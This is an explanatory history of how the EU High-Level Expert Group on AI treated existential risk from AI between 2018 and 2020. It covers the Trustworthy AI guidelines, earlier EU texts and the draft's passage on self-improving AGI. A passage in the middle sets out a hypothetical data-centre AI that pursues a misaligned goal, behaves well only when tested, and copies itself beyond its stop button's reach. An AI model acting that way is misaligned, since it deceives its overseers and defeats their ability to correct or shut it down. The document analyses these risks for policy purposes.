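# Existential risk in the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018 to 2020

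## The expert group and the idea of existential risk

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG, below "the expert group") was a panel of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. It advised the European Commission, the EU's executive body, on AI from June 2018 to July 2020. Its best-known work is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the Guidelines), a voluntary framework for organisations that develop or use AI. The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and the final text on 8 April 2019.

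The group's 52 members included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a leading funder of research on existential risk, which is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its prospects. The draft Guidelines contained a sub-section on long-term dangers from AI, including general AI that improves itself. The final text kept only a short paragraph, with a footnote about the members' disagreement. The sub-section was cut even though Tallinn was a member and the group argued about general AI until the last hour of its last meeting before adoption, as its coordinator, Smuha (2019), reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Part of the explanation lies in the drafting. Another part predates the group's first meeting and lies in how EU institutions had treated advanced AI and what the Commission asked its experts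 to do.

### Severity and timing

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One example would be an AI system that surpasses its makers and permanently escapes human control. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover. One example would be a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people but from which the world recovered. Existential risks are a minority of catastrophic risks.

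"Long-term risk" means any harm, grave or slight, that people expect to arise far in the future. For example, people may lose the habit of reading maps over the next sixty years because software does it for them, which would be a fairly mild long-term risk. Nuclear war, which some researchers count as an existential risk, could start this week.

Policy writing does not always separate the severity of a risk from its likelihood and timing. In March 2019, a few weeks before the final Guidelines appeared, Boucher (2019) contrasted two things called AI in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a briefing for the European Parliament. One was a tool for the early diagnosis of cancer, which already existed. The other was self-replicating robots with "extreme implications for humanity centuries from now", which he called "a speculated and unlikely future". This description combines severity, remoteness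 and improbability. Someone who worries about existential risk would want to consider each separately, because a small chance of extinction may still call for preparation, and because the date is itself in dispute.

Most of the argument about dates concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do any intellectual task that a human can. Systems at the time were narrow, each handling tasks within one domain. Smuha noted in 2019 that AGI did not exist, that experts widely disputed whether anyone could build it, and that several research labs in Europe and elsewhere were trying to. AGI is a level of ability rather than a risk in itself, and the argument linking it to existential risk depends on recursive self-improvement. A machine that can do any intellectual task can also do AI research, so it might build a more capable successor, which would do the same. The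 fear is that this process ends in a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, whose goals differ from people's and which nobody can stop.

Tallinn had helped to found two organisations that work on such questions. In 2012 he set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. It studies AI alongside other threats such as engineered pandemics. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in the United States in 2014, campaigns on policy and funds research, mainly on AI. In 2017 it brought researchers together at Asilomar in California to agree on 23 principles for AI, including one on catastrophic and existential risks and one on recursive self-improvement.

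### What EU bodies had said before June 2018

A European Parliament draft described existential risk from AI, though not by that name, before the expert group was formed. In 2016 the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs was preparing a resolution on the civil law of robots, and Mady Delvaux of Luxembourg was the rapporteur (the member who drafts the text). Her draft of 31 May, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), had a recital, one of the "whereas" clauses that give the reasons for a resolution, on AI that surpasses human intellectual capacity. Delvaux thought this possible "within the space of a few decades". Without preparation, she wrote, it could challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

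The committee removed the references to control, destiny and survival, and replaced "a few decades" with "the long-term". The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee sent to the full Parliament on 27 January 2017, reduces the recital to a single line saying only that AI might overtake human intellect "in the long-term". Parliament adopted that line unchanged on 16 February 2017. The committee's text gives no reasons for the edit, so it is not clear evidence of hostility. The committee also cut Delvaux's remark that robotics and AI held the potential for "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. It seems to have wanted a more sober text on both the risks and the benefits.

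Elsewhere the resolution gave more attention to the long term. Delvaux had asked for research programmes with a "short-term verification of the outcomes" to find out what the real risks were. The European Parliament's adopted text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), instead called on the Commission and the Member States to stimulate research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" and to encourage a public dialogue as soon as possible. Members considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times, and a model licence in the annex would require robot designers to build in kill switches. The legislative proposal they requested, though, was to address legal questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", beginning with civil liability for damage caused by robots. As EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained, the Commission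 did not have to follow this request, although it had to give reasons for a refusal.

Three months later the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, workers and other civil society groups and advises the EU institutions, took up AI on its own initiative. Its rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the workers' group who later joined the expert group. She explicitly put superintelligence on the agenda. The committee's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as one of eleven areas of societal concern, alongside privacy, work and warfare.

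EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the text that the responsible section of the committee approved on 4 May 2017, discusses superintelligence briefly. In it, Muller cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that general AI would mean the end of humanity, because it would go on developing itself at a pace people could not match. She mentioned experts who therefore favour a kill switch or reset button. She considered the discussion of superintelligence important, but thought that it dominated at that moment and overshadowed the debate about the effects of AI already in use. She wanted a debate free of both doom scenarios and extreme downplaying.

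Muller's claim that superintelligence overshadows present-day problems is an early form of an objection that existential-risk researchers have faced ever since. The opinion offers no evidence for the claim, and it gives more space to present-day problems, with two paragraphs on superintelligence at the end of a long list. Muller may have been thinking of newspapers and conferences, where Hawking's remarks had spread widely.

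The opinion also made a practical proposal that did not depend on whether AGI is possible. Muller asked policymakers, industry, academics and civil society to watch jointly for "gamechangers", so that they could act in time through law, policy or self-regulation. The technical gamechangers were striking advances in AI abilities that might signal the arrival of general AI, and the social ones included large job losses with no replacement work in sight. The opinion's overarching principle was what the EESC called "human-in-command", under which machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. Muller said in the EESC's press release that people should also decide if, when and how they use AI in daily life. The full committee adopted the opinion on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish text in the Official Journal, EESC's *Sztuczna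 inteligencja* (2017).

Parliament returned to the subject that autumn. STOA, its unit for assessing science and technology, held a workshop in Brussels on 19 October 2017. The psychologist Steven Pinker opened it with a lecture arguing that human life is getting better and will probably continue to do so. Four speakers then debated whether such optimism is rational when it comes to AI (STOA, 2018). Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, held that AI is good at specific tasks and will never have the general intelligence it would need to threaten humanity, according to STOA's workshop report (2017). Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, expected large and varied effects and wanted careful thought about how to shape them. One panellist argued that extinction is unlikely but that the stakes are high enough that it must be considered seriously, as the University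 of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) reported.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz who would also join the expert group, asked the audience to distinguish long-term possibilities from nearer ones. According to CSaP's summary, his examples were a superhuman intelligence by 2070 and a spike in unemployment in 2030, the likelier of the two. He thought governments should address both, with a separate policy for each. Muller, by contrast, worried that the distant question crowded out the present one.

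The four speakers turned their contributions into essays, which Parliament published on 26 March 2018 as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* The fourth author was Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Gothenburg who had written a book on the dangers of future technologies. In a later, longer version of his essay, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, Metzinger described one class of risk as probably distant, highly uncertain and potentially enormous in its damage. His main example was artificial consciousness. Machines able to suffer could be copied in vast numbers, so he wanted a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. He wrote that political institutions had proved "systematically blind" to risks of this type and tended to dismiss them as "mere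 science fiction". The victims in this scenario are machines, so it does not fit neatly under the usual definition of existential risk. But he also raised the classic worry of existential-risk researchers, asking under what conditions it would be rational to abandon research that might lead to self-optimising systems "not reliably aligned with human values".

The collection did not commit Parliament to anything, but it shows that the arguments on both sides were available in Brussels in an official publication three months before the expert group first met.

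The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), a body of academics who advise the Commission, published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* on 9 March 2018. The statement influenced the expert group more than the other documents of that spring did, but it contains nothing on extinction, superintelligence or general AI. Its concerns are responsibility, democratic control, self-driving cars, weapons, privacy and the opacity of machine learning. From these the EGE derived nine principles, starting with human dignity and ending with sustainability.

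In places they came close to discussing existential risk. They remarked that Google Brain was developing AI that "allegedly builds AI better and faster than humans can", which would be the first step of recursive self-improvement. They concluded from this that humans can no longer follow how such systems reach their results. They called the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles one of the leading initiatives for responsible AI, but did not discuss the two principles that deal with existential risk and self-improvement. They also complained of a blind spot in regulatory foresight, but were referring to technologies likely to arrive "in the next decade".

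The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies held that autonomy in the moral sense is the capacity to set norms for oneself, and that only human beings have it. On this view, no artefact can be morally autonomous, however advanced. An "artificial moral agent", meaning a machine that reaches its own normative judgments and acts on them autonomously, is then close to a contradiction in terms. The later draft Guidelines nonetheless listed such agents among possible long-term concerns.

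The Commission told the expert group to build on the EGE's work. According to Smuha, a representative of the EGE presented its statement at the group's first meeting, and it became the first theoretical input to the Guidelines. The experts therefore started from a text that left out the question of existential risk.

### What the Commission asked for

A Commission expert group is an advisory body that the Commission appoints to obtain outside knowledge. It cannot create binding legal rules, as Smuha points out in reply to critics who faulted the Guidelines for being voluntary. The Commission may adopt, change or ignore its advice. Under the expert group's rules of procedure, members adopted documents by consensus and voted only if consensus proved impossible. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. A consensus rule keeps one camp from imposing its views on another.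 It probably also favours short texts where members are deeply divided, since any added sentence may meet an objection.

The group came out of the EU's first AI strategy. The European Council of heads of state or government had invited the Commission to propose a European approach, and the Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* on 25 April 2018. Smuha summarises the strategy's three pillars as more investment in AI, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. The call for experts had already gone out on 9 March, the day of the EGE statement. In a piece carried by EU Reporter, Muller welcomed the planned group as fully answering the EESC's requests, the first of which was for a European ethical code. Nearly 500 people applied. The Commission chose 52 from 28 countries, and 44% of them were women.

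The Commission wanted two documents from the experts. The Guidelines were for practitioners, the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI. The Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI (the Recommendations) were for the EU institutions and the Member States. The announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, gave the experts until the end of 2018 for a first draft of the Guidelines and until mid-2019 for the Recommendations. Smuha considered this very little time for a group of that size to write two reports, and members also complained about it.

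| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2018 | The Commission opens the call for experts; the EGE issues its statement |
| 25 April 2018 | The Commission publishes its AI strategy |
| 14 June 2018 | The Commission appoints the 52 members |
| Late June 2018 | The group meets for the first time |
| 18 December 2018 | The group publishes the draft Guidelines; a six-week consultation brings in over 500 comments |
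| 8 April 2019 | The group publishes the final Guidelines, and the Commission welcomes them the same day |
| 26 June 2019 | The group publishes the Recommendations |
| July 2020 | The group issues the final version of its assessment list for AI developers and ends its work |

This assignment did not rule out existential risk. In its announcement of 14 June 2018, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), the European Commission asked the group to advise on "mid-and long-term challenges and opportunities", wording that a member who wanted to discuss AGI could cite.

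The Commission did not say how many years it meant by "long-term", but it planned to use the advice for policy development, the evaluation of existing legislation and a "next-generation digital strategy". All of these run on a cycle of a few years, roughly the life of one Commission and the start of the next. The strategy's three pillars also suggest a fairly short horizon, since investment programmes, retraining and the repair of liability law are work for the coming decade. The Commission probably meant the period after its current programmes and had given little thought to AGI. EU documents of these years use the phrase for very different spans. Parliament's lawyers planned for 10 to 15 years, Metzinger spoke of 2070, and Boucher of centuries.

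The European Commission's request for long-term advice applied to the Recommendations. For the Guidelines, it gave a separate list of topics: fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and the effect on fundamental rights, including privacy, dignity, consumer protection and non-discrimination. The list was open-ended, and safety could in principle include machines that escape human control. Still, members who wanted the Guidelines to cover AGI were asking for something the Commission allowed but had not requested. They would have to fit it into a document for people building and using the AI systems of 2018.

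## How the Trustworthy AI framework works and which risks it registers

That document moves from the abstract to the concrete. The experts called their goal Trustworthy AI, which in the final text means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. They begin with the fundamental rights protected by the EU Treaties and the EU Charter, and derive ethical principles from them. They then turn the principles into requirements for AI systems, and the requirements into a list of questions for the people who build or deploy those systems. Because each level is based on the one above, a risk left out early is unlikely to appear in the final questions.

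### From rights to questions

An example in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) starts from human dignity. Every person has inherent worth, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. Respecting autonomy requires informed consent, so developers have to tell people enough about a system for them to decide whether to use it.

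The Council of Europe had also used rights as the basis for its 1997 convention on biomedicine. The experts also thought that decades of agreed application made rights clearer and more predictable for companies and users. The group's 52 very different members could all accept rights, and Smuha describes the choice as an important step towards common ground.

The draft has five principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and know who answers for it. The group dropped beneficence from the final text, which has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Smuha names beneficence, alongside AGI, as one of the group's most controversial points.

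Ten requirements in the draft became seven in the final text, mostly by merger. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a short official summary, has them in this order:

| Requirement in the final text | Matching requirements in the draft |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety |
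| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None, though the draft mentions the environment under non-maleficence |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The assessment list turns the requirements into questions. The experts meant it for the individuals or teams responsible for a system, from data gathering to everyday use, and warned them not to treat it as a box-ticking exercise. They planned to adapt it to four cases: medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. Smuha reports that the timetable made it impossible to test the list on such cases before publication. Organisations tried it out between June and December 2019, and the group revised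 it in 2020.

### Practitioners, contexts and rights

The experts wrote for practitioners, who can answer only for their own systems. A team can clean its training data or add a human check, but it cannot control what its competitors do. If twenty laboratories each run an independent 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 18%. Each laboratory might consider its own 1% acceptable, and its completed assessment list would look the same whether it had nineteen rivals or none. Competition could also raise the 1% if companies cut back on testing to keep up.

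The group did recognise a collective danger in one case, lethal autonomous weapons. In the draft, the experts warned of an "uncontrollable arms race" and supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position. The remedy there was law and diplomacy, and the group had reserved questions of regulation for its Recommendations. This may partly explain why the Guidelines do not discuss races between civilian developers.

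The second choice was to judge each application in its context. The experts pointed out that a system recommending songs does not raise the same concerns as one recommending a critical medical treatment. This approach is sensible for narrow AI, because an assessor can judge most of the danger from how the system is used. It works less well for a general capability, because an AGI could recommend songs for one customer and write malicious software for another. An assessment of the first use would be reassuring but almost useless for judging the system's danger.

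Two parts of the draft partly make up for this. The experts wrote that developers should consider other foreseeable uses of their technology, including malicious ones. They also held that, other things being equal, a more autonomous system needs more testing and stricter governance, whatever the sector. In a footnote they set out five levels of autonomy. A system at the fourth level can choose its own actions and plans once someone has given it goals. A system at the fifth has to understand the rules and conventions of its surroundings, and the experts thought some legal framework and international conventions "necessary and desirable" at that level. These levels are the nearest the requirements come to a threshold based on what a system can do, but the draft attaches no specific duty to any of them.

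The third choice, to start from rights under EU law, does not exclude extinction, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would violate the right to life of everybody alive. But it leaves out much of what existential-risk researchers care about, since they also count the loss of the people who would otherwise have lived later, and nobody holds a right to be born. The approach is also hard to apply to systems that nobody has built, because they have not yet violated anyone's rights and it is difficult to say whose they would violate.

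Rights can also be stricter than weighing harms against benefits. According to Smuha, the group added a section on trade-offs after the consultation. Under the framework, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". People who fear AGI often want this kind of rule, under which some systems are never built. But somebody has to recognise the conflict beforehand, and people disagree about whether a speculative system would create one.

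In the final framework's section on societal and environmental well-being, the European Commission says that AI should benefit all human beings, "including future generations", and that AI systems must therefore be sustainable and environmentally friendly. It does not mention that AI might prevent future generations from existing.

### What became of the Asilomar Principles

The draft's five principles came from AI4People, a project that the institute Atomium-EISMD launched in February 2018. The project's scientific committee published its results on 26 November 2018, about three weeks before the draft Guidelines appeared. Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher who chaired the committee, also belonged to the expert group, as did his co-authors Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi.

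Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, looked for what 47 principles from six existing documents had in common, because they did not want to add another list. Nearly all of the principles fitted under the four classic principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). They added a fifth, explicability, because all six documents referred in some way to understanding AI decisions and holding someone to account for them.

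One of the six documents was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Tallinn had spoken or sat on a panel at the conference that produced them, as had his two fellow founders of the Cambridge centre, according to CSER (2017). The last five of the 23 principles come under the heading "Longer-term issues", and they lost most of their content on the way to the draft:

| Asilomar principle | In Floridi and colleagues | In the draft's five principles |
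|---|---|---|
| 19. Capability caution: avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI | A need for caution, under non-maleficence | Absent |
| 20. Importance: plan for advanced AI as a possible profound change in the history of life | Absent | Absent |
| 21. Risks: match planning and mitigation to expected impact, especially for catastrophic or existential risks | Absent | Absent |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement: strict safety and control measures | A threat, under non-maleficence | Absent |
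| 23. Common good: develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | "Common good" in general, under beneficence | A general duty to do good |

Floridi and colleagues argue that their five principles capture the meaning of each of the 47. This is only partly true of principle 21. "Do no harm" forbids extinction, which is a harm, but principle 21 is mainly about proportion. It ties the effort put into reducing a risk to the risk's expected impact, which is roughly its probability multiplied by its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 has an expected toll of 7.6 million deaths. Anyone who accepts both the principle and the estimate should put great effort into prevention. "Do no harm" contains no such weighting, so a developer who has dealt with privacy and bias could reasonably think they had complied.

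Floridi and colleagues' version also changes the meaning of Asilomar Principle 19, which warns against assuming that AI will stop at some level of ability. They speak of a need for "caution" around upper limits on future capabilities, which a reader could easily take as advice to be careful with powerful systems. The original principle bears directly on the argument about AGI because it counts against dismissing AGI as impossible.

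The paper may have left out existential risk simply because a method that looks for common ground tends to exclude outliers. But the paper did include some outliers. It reports that only the European Group on Ethics wanted to defend "solidarity", for example in health insurance, and it includes solidarity in the heading of its section on justice. It gives no reason for leaving out existential risk.

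One of the four main risks in the paper is loss of control. People could hand over more and more tasks to AI until they can no longer monitor it or correct its errors, so that harms accumulate and become entrenched. Under autonomy, the paper calls for any delegation to a machine to remain reversible, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Existential-risk researchers have a similar fear that people will delegate control to AI and be unable to take it back.

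The expert group condensed the material a second time and dropped what was left of the long-term principles. Non-maleficence in the draft covers physical, psychological, financial and social harm, with attention to vulnerable groups, data, political polarisation and the environment. Autonomy becomes mainly a set of rights for consumers and users, such as the right to know they are dealing with an AI system and the right to opt out. Control over the machine itself appears one level below the principles, in the requirement on human oversight. Recursive self-improvement appears only in the passage on the longer term, which does not feed into the assessment list.

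### A capable system on the assessment list

The list applies only to systems that count as AI. The draft's glossary defines AI as systems "designed by humans" that, given a complex goal, perceive their environment, interpret the data, reason about it and decide on the best action. AGI would fit, since the definition sets no limit on the range of goals. Read literally, the definition would exclude a system produced by recursive self-improvement, because its designer is another machine, though this is probably an accident of wording.

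The High-Level Expert Group on AI explained its definition at greater length in a separate paper, *A Definition of AI* (2018). According to the European Commission's *A definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the paper was meant to prevent misunderstandings and give non-experts a shared basis for discussion. It describes general AI as a system able to perform most human activities, and mentions it mainly to contrast it with the narrow systems then in use.

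A hypothetical company uses an AI system to cut the electricity bill of its data centres. The system writes its own software, rents computing power from outside suppliers and keeps learning while it works, and it does most of this better than the company's engineers. In training it acquired the goal of keeping the measured bill low by any means, which differs slightly from the intended goal. Being switched off would interfere with the goal it acquired. The system behaves well whenever the engineers test it, because good behaviour leads to wider use.

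The engineers fill in the assessment list, quoted here in its December 2018 wording. (The April 2019 list covers the same safeguards under the first two of the seven requirements.) On human oversight, they have to say whether people can take control "in each stage", whether a self-learning system has a "stop button", and how the system operates without human control. An honest answer would record that the system can rent computers without asking anyone, and a careful company might remove that ability at once. But the engineers can truthfully say that the system has a stop button even if it has copied itself to machines that the button does not reach.

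The questions on resilience to attack would lead the company to protect the system against criminals who want to steal or redirect it, which is a serious danger with a system this capable. But the questions cover only attacks on the system, so the engineers do not have to consider whether the system itself might attack the company's defences.

For the fallback plan, they have to assess the impact of three kinds of failure: wrong results, unavailability, and socially unacceptable results such as bias. Where the impact is unacceptable, they should set thresholds that trigger a fallback, such as switching to fixed rules or pausing until a human operator approves the next step. This helps with any fault that somebody notices in time. But the hypothetical system is always available and its results look excellent. It fails by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is not one of the three kinds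 of failure the plan covers.

Another question is whether the company has a strategy to test that its product meets its goals. Tests would reveal an obvious mismatch, but not one that appears only when nobody is testing. The High-Level Expert Group on AI came close to this problem elsewhere in the draft, under the requirement on AI autonomy. The experts wanted systems to "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser", that is, when people correct them less often, but they did not turn this into a question.

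The safety questions are open-ended. The company needs a process to classify and assess potential risks, and an engineer worried about loss of control could enter it there, but nothing prompts engineers who have never heard of the problem to consider it. The list does not address how capable a system may become before someone outside the company has to agree, what to do about a system that can design its own successor, or rival companies building the same thing. The questions also do not distinguish damage that the company could repair from damage that nobody could, although a fallback plan is useful only if people can still carry it out.

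The experts do not deserve much blame for omitting a question about hidden goals. They wrote the list for the narrow systems of 2018 and called it preliminary and incomplete, and nobody at the time had a reliable test for such goals. The question could still have been useful, because teams would have had to admit that they had no good answer.

### The word "trustworthy"

The experts organised the framework around trust because, they wrote, without it citizens and consumers might be slow to take up AI, and Europe would lose much of the economic and social benefit. Floridi and colleagues likewise treated the underuse of AI as a loss to society, and "misplaced concerns" as one of its causes. Focusing on trust favours risks that put off a customer or a patient, such as biased decisions, leaked data or a diagnosis that no one can explain, over a small chance of disaster for everybody, which hardly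 affects whether someone buys a particular product.

Critics of the draft argued that it makes no sense to call a machine trustworthy, because trust exists only between persons. Philosophers often make a similar point by distinguishing trust from reliance. A friend who breaks a promise has betrayed the person who trusted them, whereas someone whose shelf collapses is only disappointed. On this view, the phrase "Trustworthy AI" gives a product a moral quality that only its makers could have.

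Smuha reports that the group replied in the final text by explaining that trustworthiness concerns the system in its overall context, including the people and processes involved throughout its life cycle. The group had already partly taken this view in the draft, which referred to trust in the rules that govern AI and in the companies and public bodies behind it, as well as in the technology.

This is a good answer for ordinary products. A patient whose hospital uses diagnostic software can reasonably ask whether the manufacturer tested it honestly and whether the doctors check its results. The answer also gives assessors a reason to examine a company's incentives and habits, which matter as much for catastrophic risks as for small ones. But it assumes that the people around the system remain in control of it. The system in the electricity example would be dangerous even if its engineers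 were conscientious and honest.

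## The passage on longer-term risk, from draft to final text

The draft Guidelines discuss AI that drifts away from its makers' intentions mainly in sub-section 5.5, "Potential longer-term concerns". It ends the first chapter, after the ethical principles, and is the last of five "critical concerns". The other four are identifying people without their consent, AI systems that people mistake for humans, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and lethal autonomous weapons. The sub-section runs to about 500 words with its footnotes, while the April 2019 version of the passage has fewer than 150.

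### The December 2018 wording

The High-Level Expert Group on AI opened the list of concerns with a notice that it had "sparked lively discussions", that members had not agreed on how far these areas raise concerns, and that they might later shorten or edit the list. Of the five concerns, including one about weapons, only the passage on longer-term risk has its own notice. In it, the experts called the sub-section "highly controversial", repeated that they had not agreed, and asked the public for specific input. They asked for views again in the last sentence.

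The passage starts from the narrow AI of 2018, which needed trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets. With a longer time horizon, the experts wrote, "critical long-term concerns can be identified", although these are "by their very nature speculative". They gave three examples, each explained in a footnote: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and AGI that improves itself recursively and without supervision. They added that all three still seemed to belong to the very distant future.

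An artificially conscious AI system would have subjective experience and could, for instance, feel pain. The experts conceded that no theory of consciousness was widely accepted. But if such systems are possible, they could suffer in large numbers, and people might have to grant some of them rights. Laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had already declared that they aimed to build artificial consciousness. These points are close to those in the essay Metzinger had written for the European Parliament. *No red lines*, a press article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members of the group, names Metzinger as one of the people behind the sub-section.

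The footnote on artificial moral agents is about responsibility. A care robot might decide by itself that it is kinder to lie to a patient about a diagnosis, and then do so. Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital chose that rule, so it is unclear who should answer for the lie. The experts thought such agents could make it hard to keep humans responsible and accountable, and could threaten people's self-determination. They noted that no existing system could make its own moral judgments and act on them.

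The footnote on AGI comes closest to the concerns of existential-risk researchers. The experts warned that a self-improving AGI "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing guarantees that its goals stay the same through a long and complex process. Even small errors could add up. In a made-up example where each generation passes on 99% of what the original designers cared about, about 90% is left after ten generations and about 37% after a hundred. The footnote's word "unsupervised" matters because people who checked every generation might notice the drift and correct it.

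The experts said this concern did not apply to current AI, or to systems that merely improve their internal models as they gather experience, a description that covers most machine learning. They also considered only one way things could go wrong, in which designers get the values right and later generations of the system lose them. The footnote does not cover cases like the data-centre system above, where the wrong goal arises during training, before the system has built any successor.

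The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the draft. The experts wrote that the harm could be "very high" and that an AGI might lose alignment, but they did not describe what a misaligned AGI might do. Readers unfamiliar with the work of Tallinn's two organisations would have had to guess why a machine with slightly wrong values was on the same list as autonomous weapons.

Only the AGI example leads to existential risk in the usual sense. Conscious machines raise the question of what people owe to machines, and artificial moral agents raise the question of who is responsible for a decision. Grouping these examples together may have reduced support for the AGI example, because a member who thought machine consciousness absurd had a reason to object to the whole sub-section.

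### An argument from low probability and high harm

The experts' argument for including these concerns fits into one long sentence and the beginning of the next. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some speculative developments in AI, such as a self-improving AGI, cannot be ruled out.
2. From today's perspective, the probability that they occur may be very low.
3. If they do occur, the harm could be very high.
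4. A sensible assessment of risk takes account of the harm as well as the probability.
5. Therefore we should keep these developments in consideration and invest resources in reducing our uncertainty about them.

The draft leaves the first and fourth premises unstated. Its conclusion is modest, because the experts mainly asked for more knowledge. This request can be reasonable even when the risk is too small to justify expensive precautions. They said in the footnote that AGI research should respect safety conditions and an "ethics of risk", but they did not propose a ban, a moratorium or a licence for it.

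The experts gave no numbers, so the ones in this illustration are invented. Suppose that a runaway AGI would cause €10 trillion in damage, and that a €1 billion precaution would prevent it. If the best estimate of the probability is 1 in 20,000, the expected damage is €10 trillion divided by 20,000, or €500 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so a government that compares only these two amounts should not pay for it.

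But the estimate of 1 in 20,000 may be an average of two possibilities. Perhaps there is a 95% chance that the technology is harmless and a 5% chance that it carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster. Research could establish which is true. If the technology turned out to be dangerous, the expected damage would be €10 billion, and the precaution would save €9 billion after its cost. A 5% chance of saving €9 billion is worth €450 million, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for the research, even though it should not yet pay for the precaution.

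This calculation requires a probability, which is difficult to supply given the experts' last footnote. The footnote explains "black swans", which the main text lists with long-term risks and unknown unknowns as matters on which to reduce uncertainty. The experts defined a black swan as a high-impact event so rare that people may never have observed it, and concluded, "Hence, probability of occurrence is not computable using scientific methods." The footnote is about black swans rather than AGI, but nobody has observed a self-improving AGI either, so the same reasoning should apply.

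If the probability is unknown, the calculation can give almost any answer. With the same invented damage of €10 trillion, a guess of one in a million gives an expected loss of €10 million, and a guess of one in a hundred gives €100 billion. The €1 billion precaution is worth its cost only on the second guess. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the experts' own remark that the probability "may" be very low, which is already a rough estimate. It also leaves unclear what the research is for if science cannot produce the number.

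However, the footnote overstates the problem. Engineers often estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened by breaking them down into parts. If a reactor's main pump fails once in a hundred years, and the backup pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts, both will fail together about once in 100,000 years, provided that the failures are independent. In 2018 there were no such failure rates for AGI, so an estimate would have been much less certain, but that does not make the probability "not computable".

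Research can also be useful without producing an exact probability. In the invented example, the government only needs to know whether the risk is above 1 in 10,000, the point at which the precaution becomes worth taking. Researchers could also study whether a program's goals survive when it rewrites its own code, the specific weakness in the footnote on AGI. An answer would make people more or less worried, even if nobody could turn it into a percentage.

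Another option is to prepare for the worst case without relying on probabilities. The experts may have had something like this in mind when they referred in the AGI footnote to "the ethics of risk mentioned above", though the draft contains no discussion under that name. A worst-case rule needs a limit, because someone can describe a catastrophe that might follow from almost any technology, or from doing without it. The draft does not explain how plausible a scenario has to be before it deserves public money. Members who considered AGI fanciful could therefore accept the general argument and still reject the example.

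The draft's executive summary fits poorly with the passage too. There the experts took it as given that "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks". This may well have been true of the systems in use in 2018, but anyone who believes that some of the largest risks have no computable probability cannot be sure that the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

### The consultation and the last meetings

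The consultation ran from 18 December 2018 to 1 February 2019, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI received over 500 comments. Anyone could fill in the online form on the website of the European AI Alliance, the Commission's public forum on AI policy. Existential-risk researchers took part, including Avin and Belfield, who submitted their *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The experts met representatives of the Member States on 22 January to hear their views.

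The public was as divided as the experts over the longer-term passage. According to Smuha, several topics attracted contradictory comments, and the "most blatant example" was whether and how to describe AGI and artificial moral agents. Some commenters also found the draft's tone too negative about AI, while others found it too optimistic. The group published a summary of the main criticisms and its responses on the same day as the final Guidelines.

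The group could act more easily where the commenters agreed. Several wanted guidance on conflicts between principles, so the experts added the section on trade-offs. Others found the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" too narrow, since Europeans also use AI from elsewhere, and the group widened the scope. Many complained that the draft confused ethics with law, so a small legal task force separated the two in the text. The comments on AGI gave the experts no clear direction. Even a majority would not have settled much, because people who choose to fill in a form are not a representative sample of the public, and how many people hold an opinion about AGI is weak evidence about whether it is possible.

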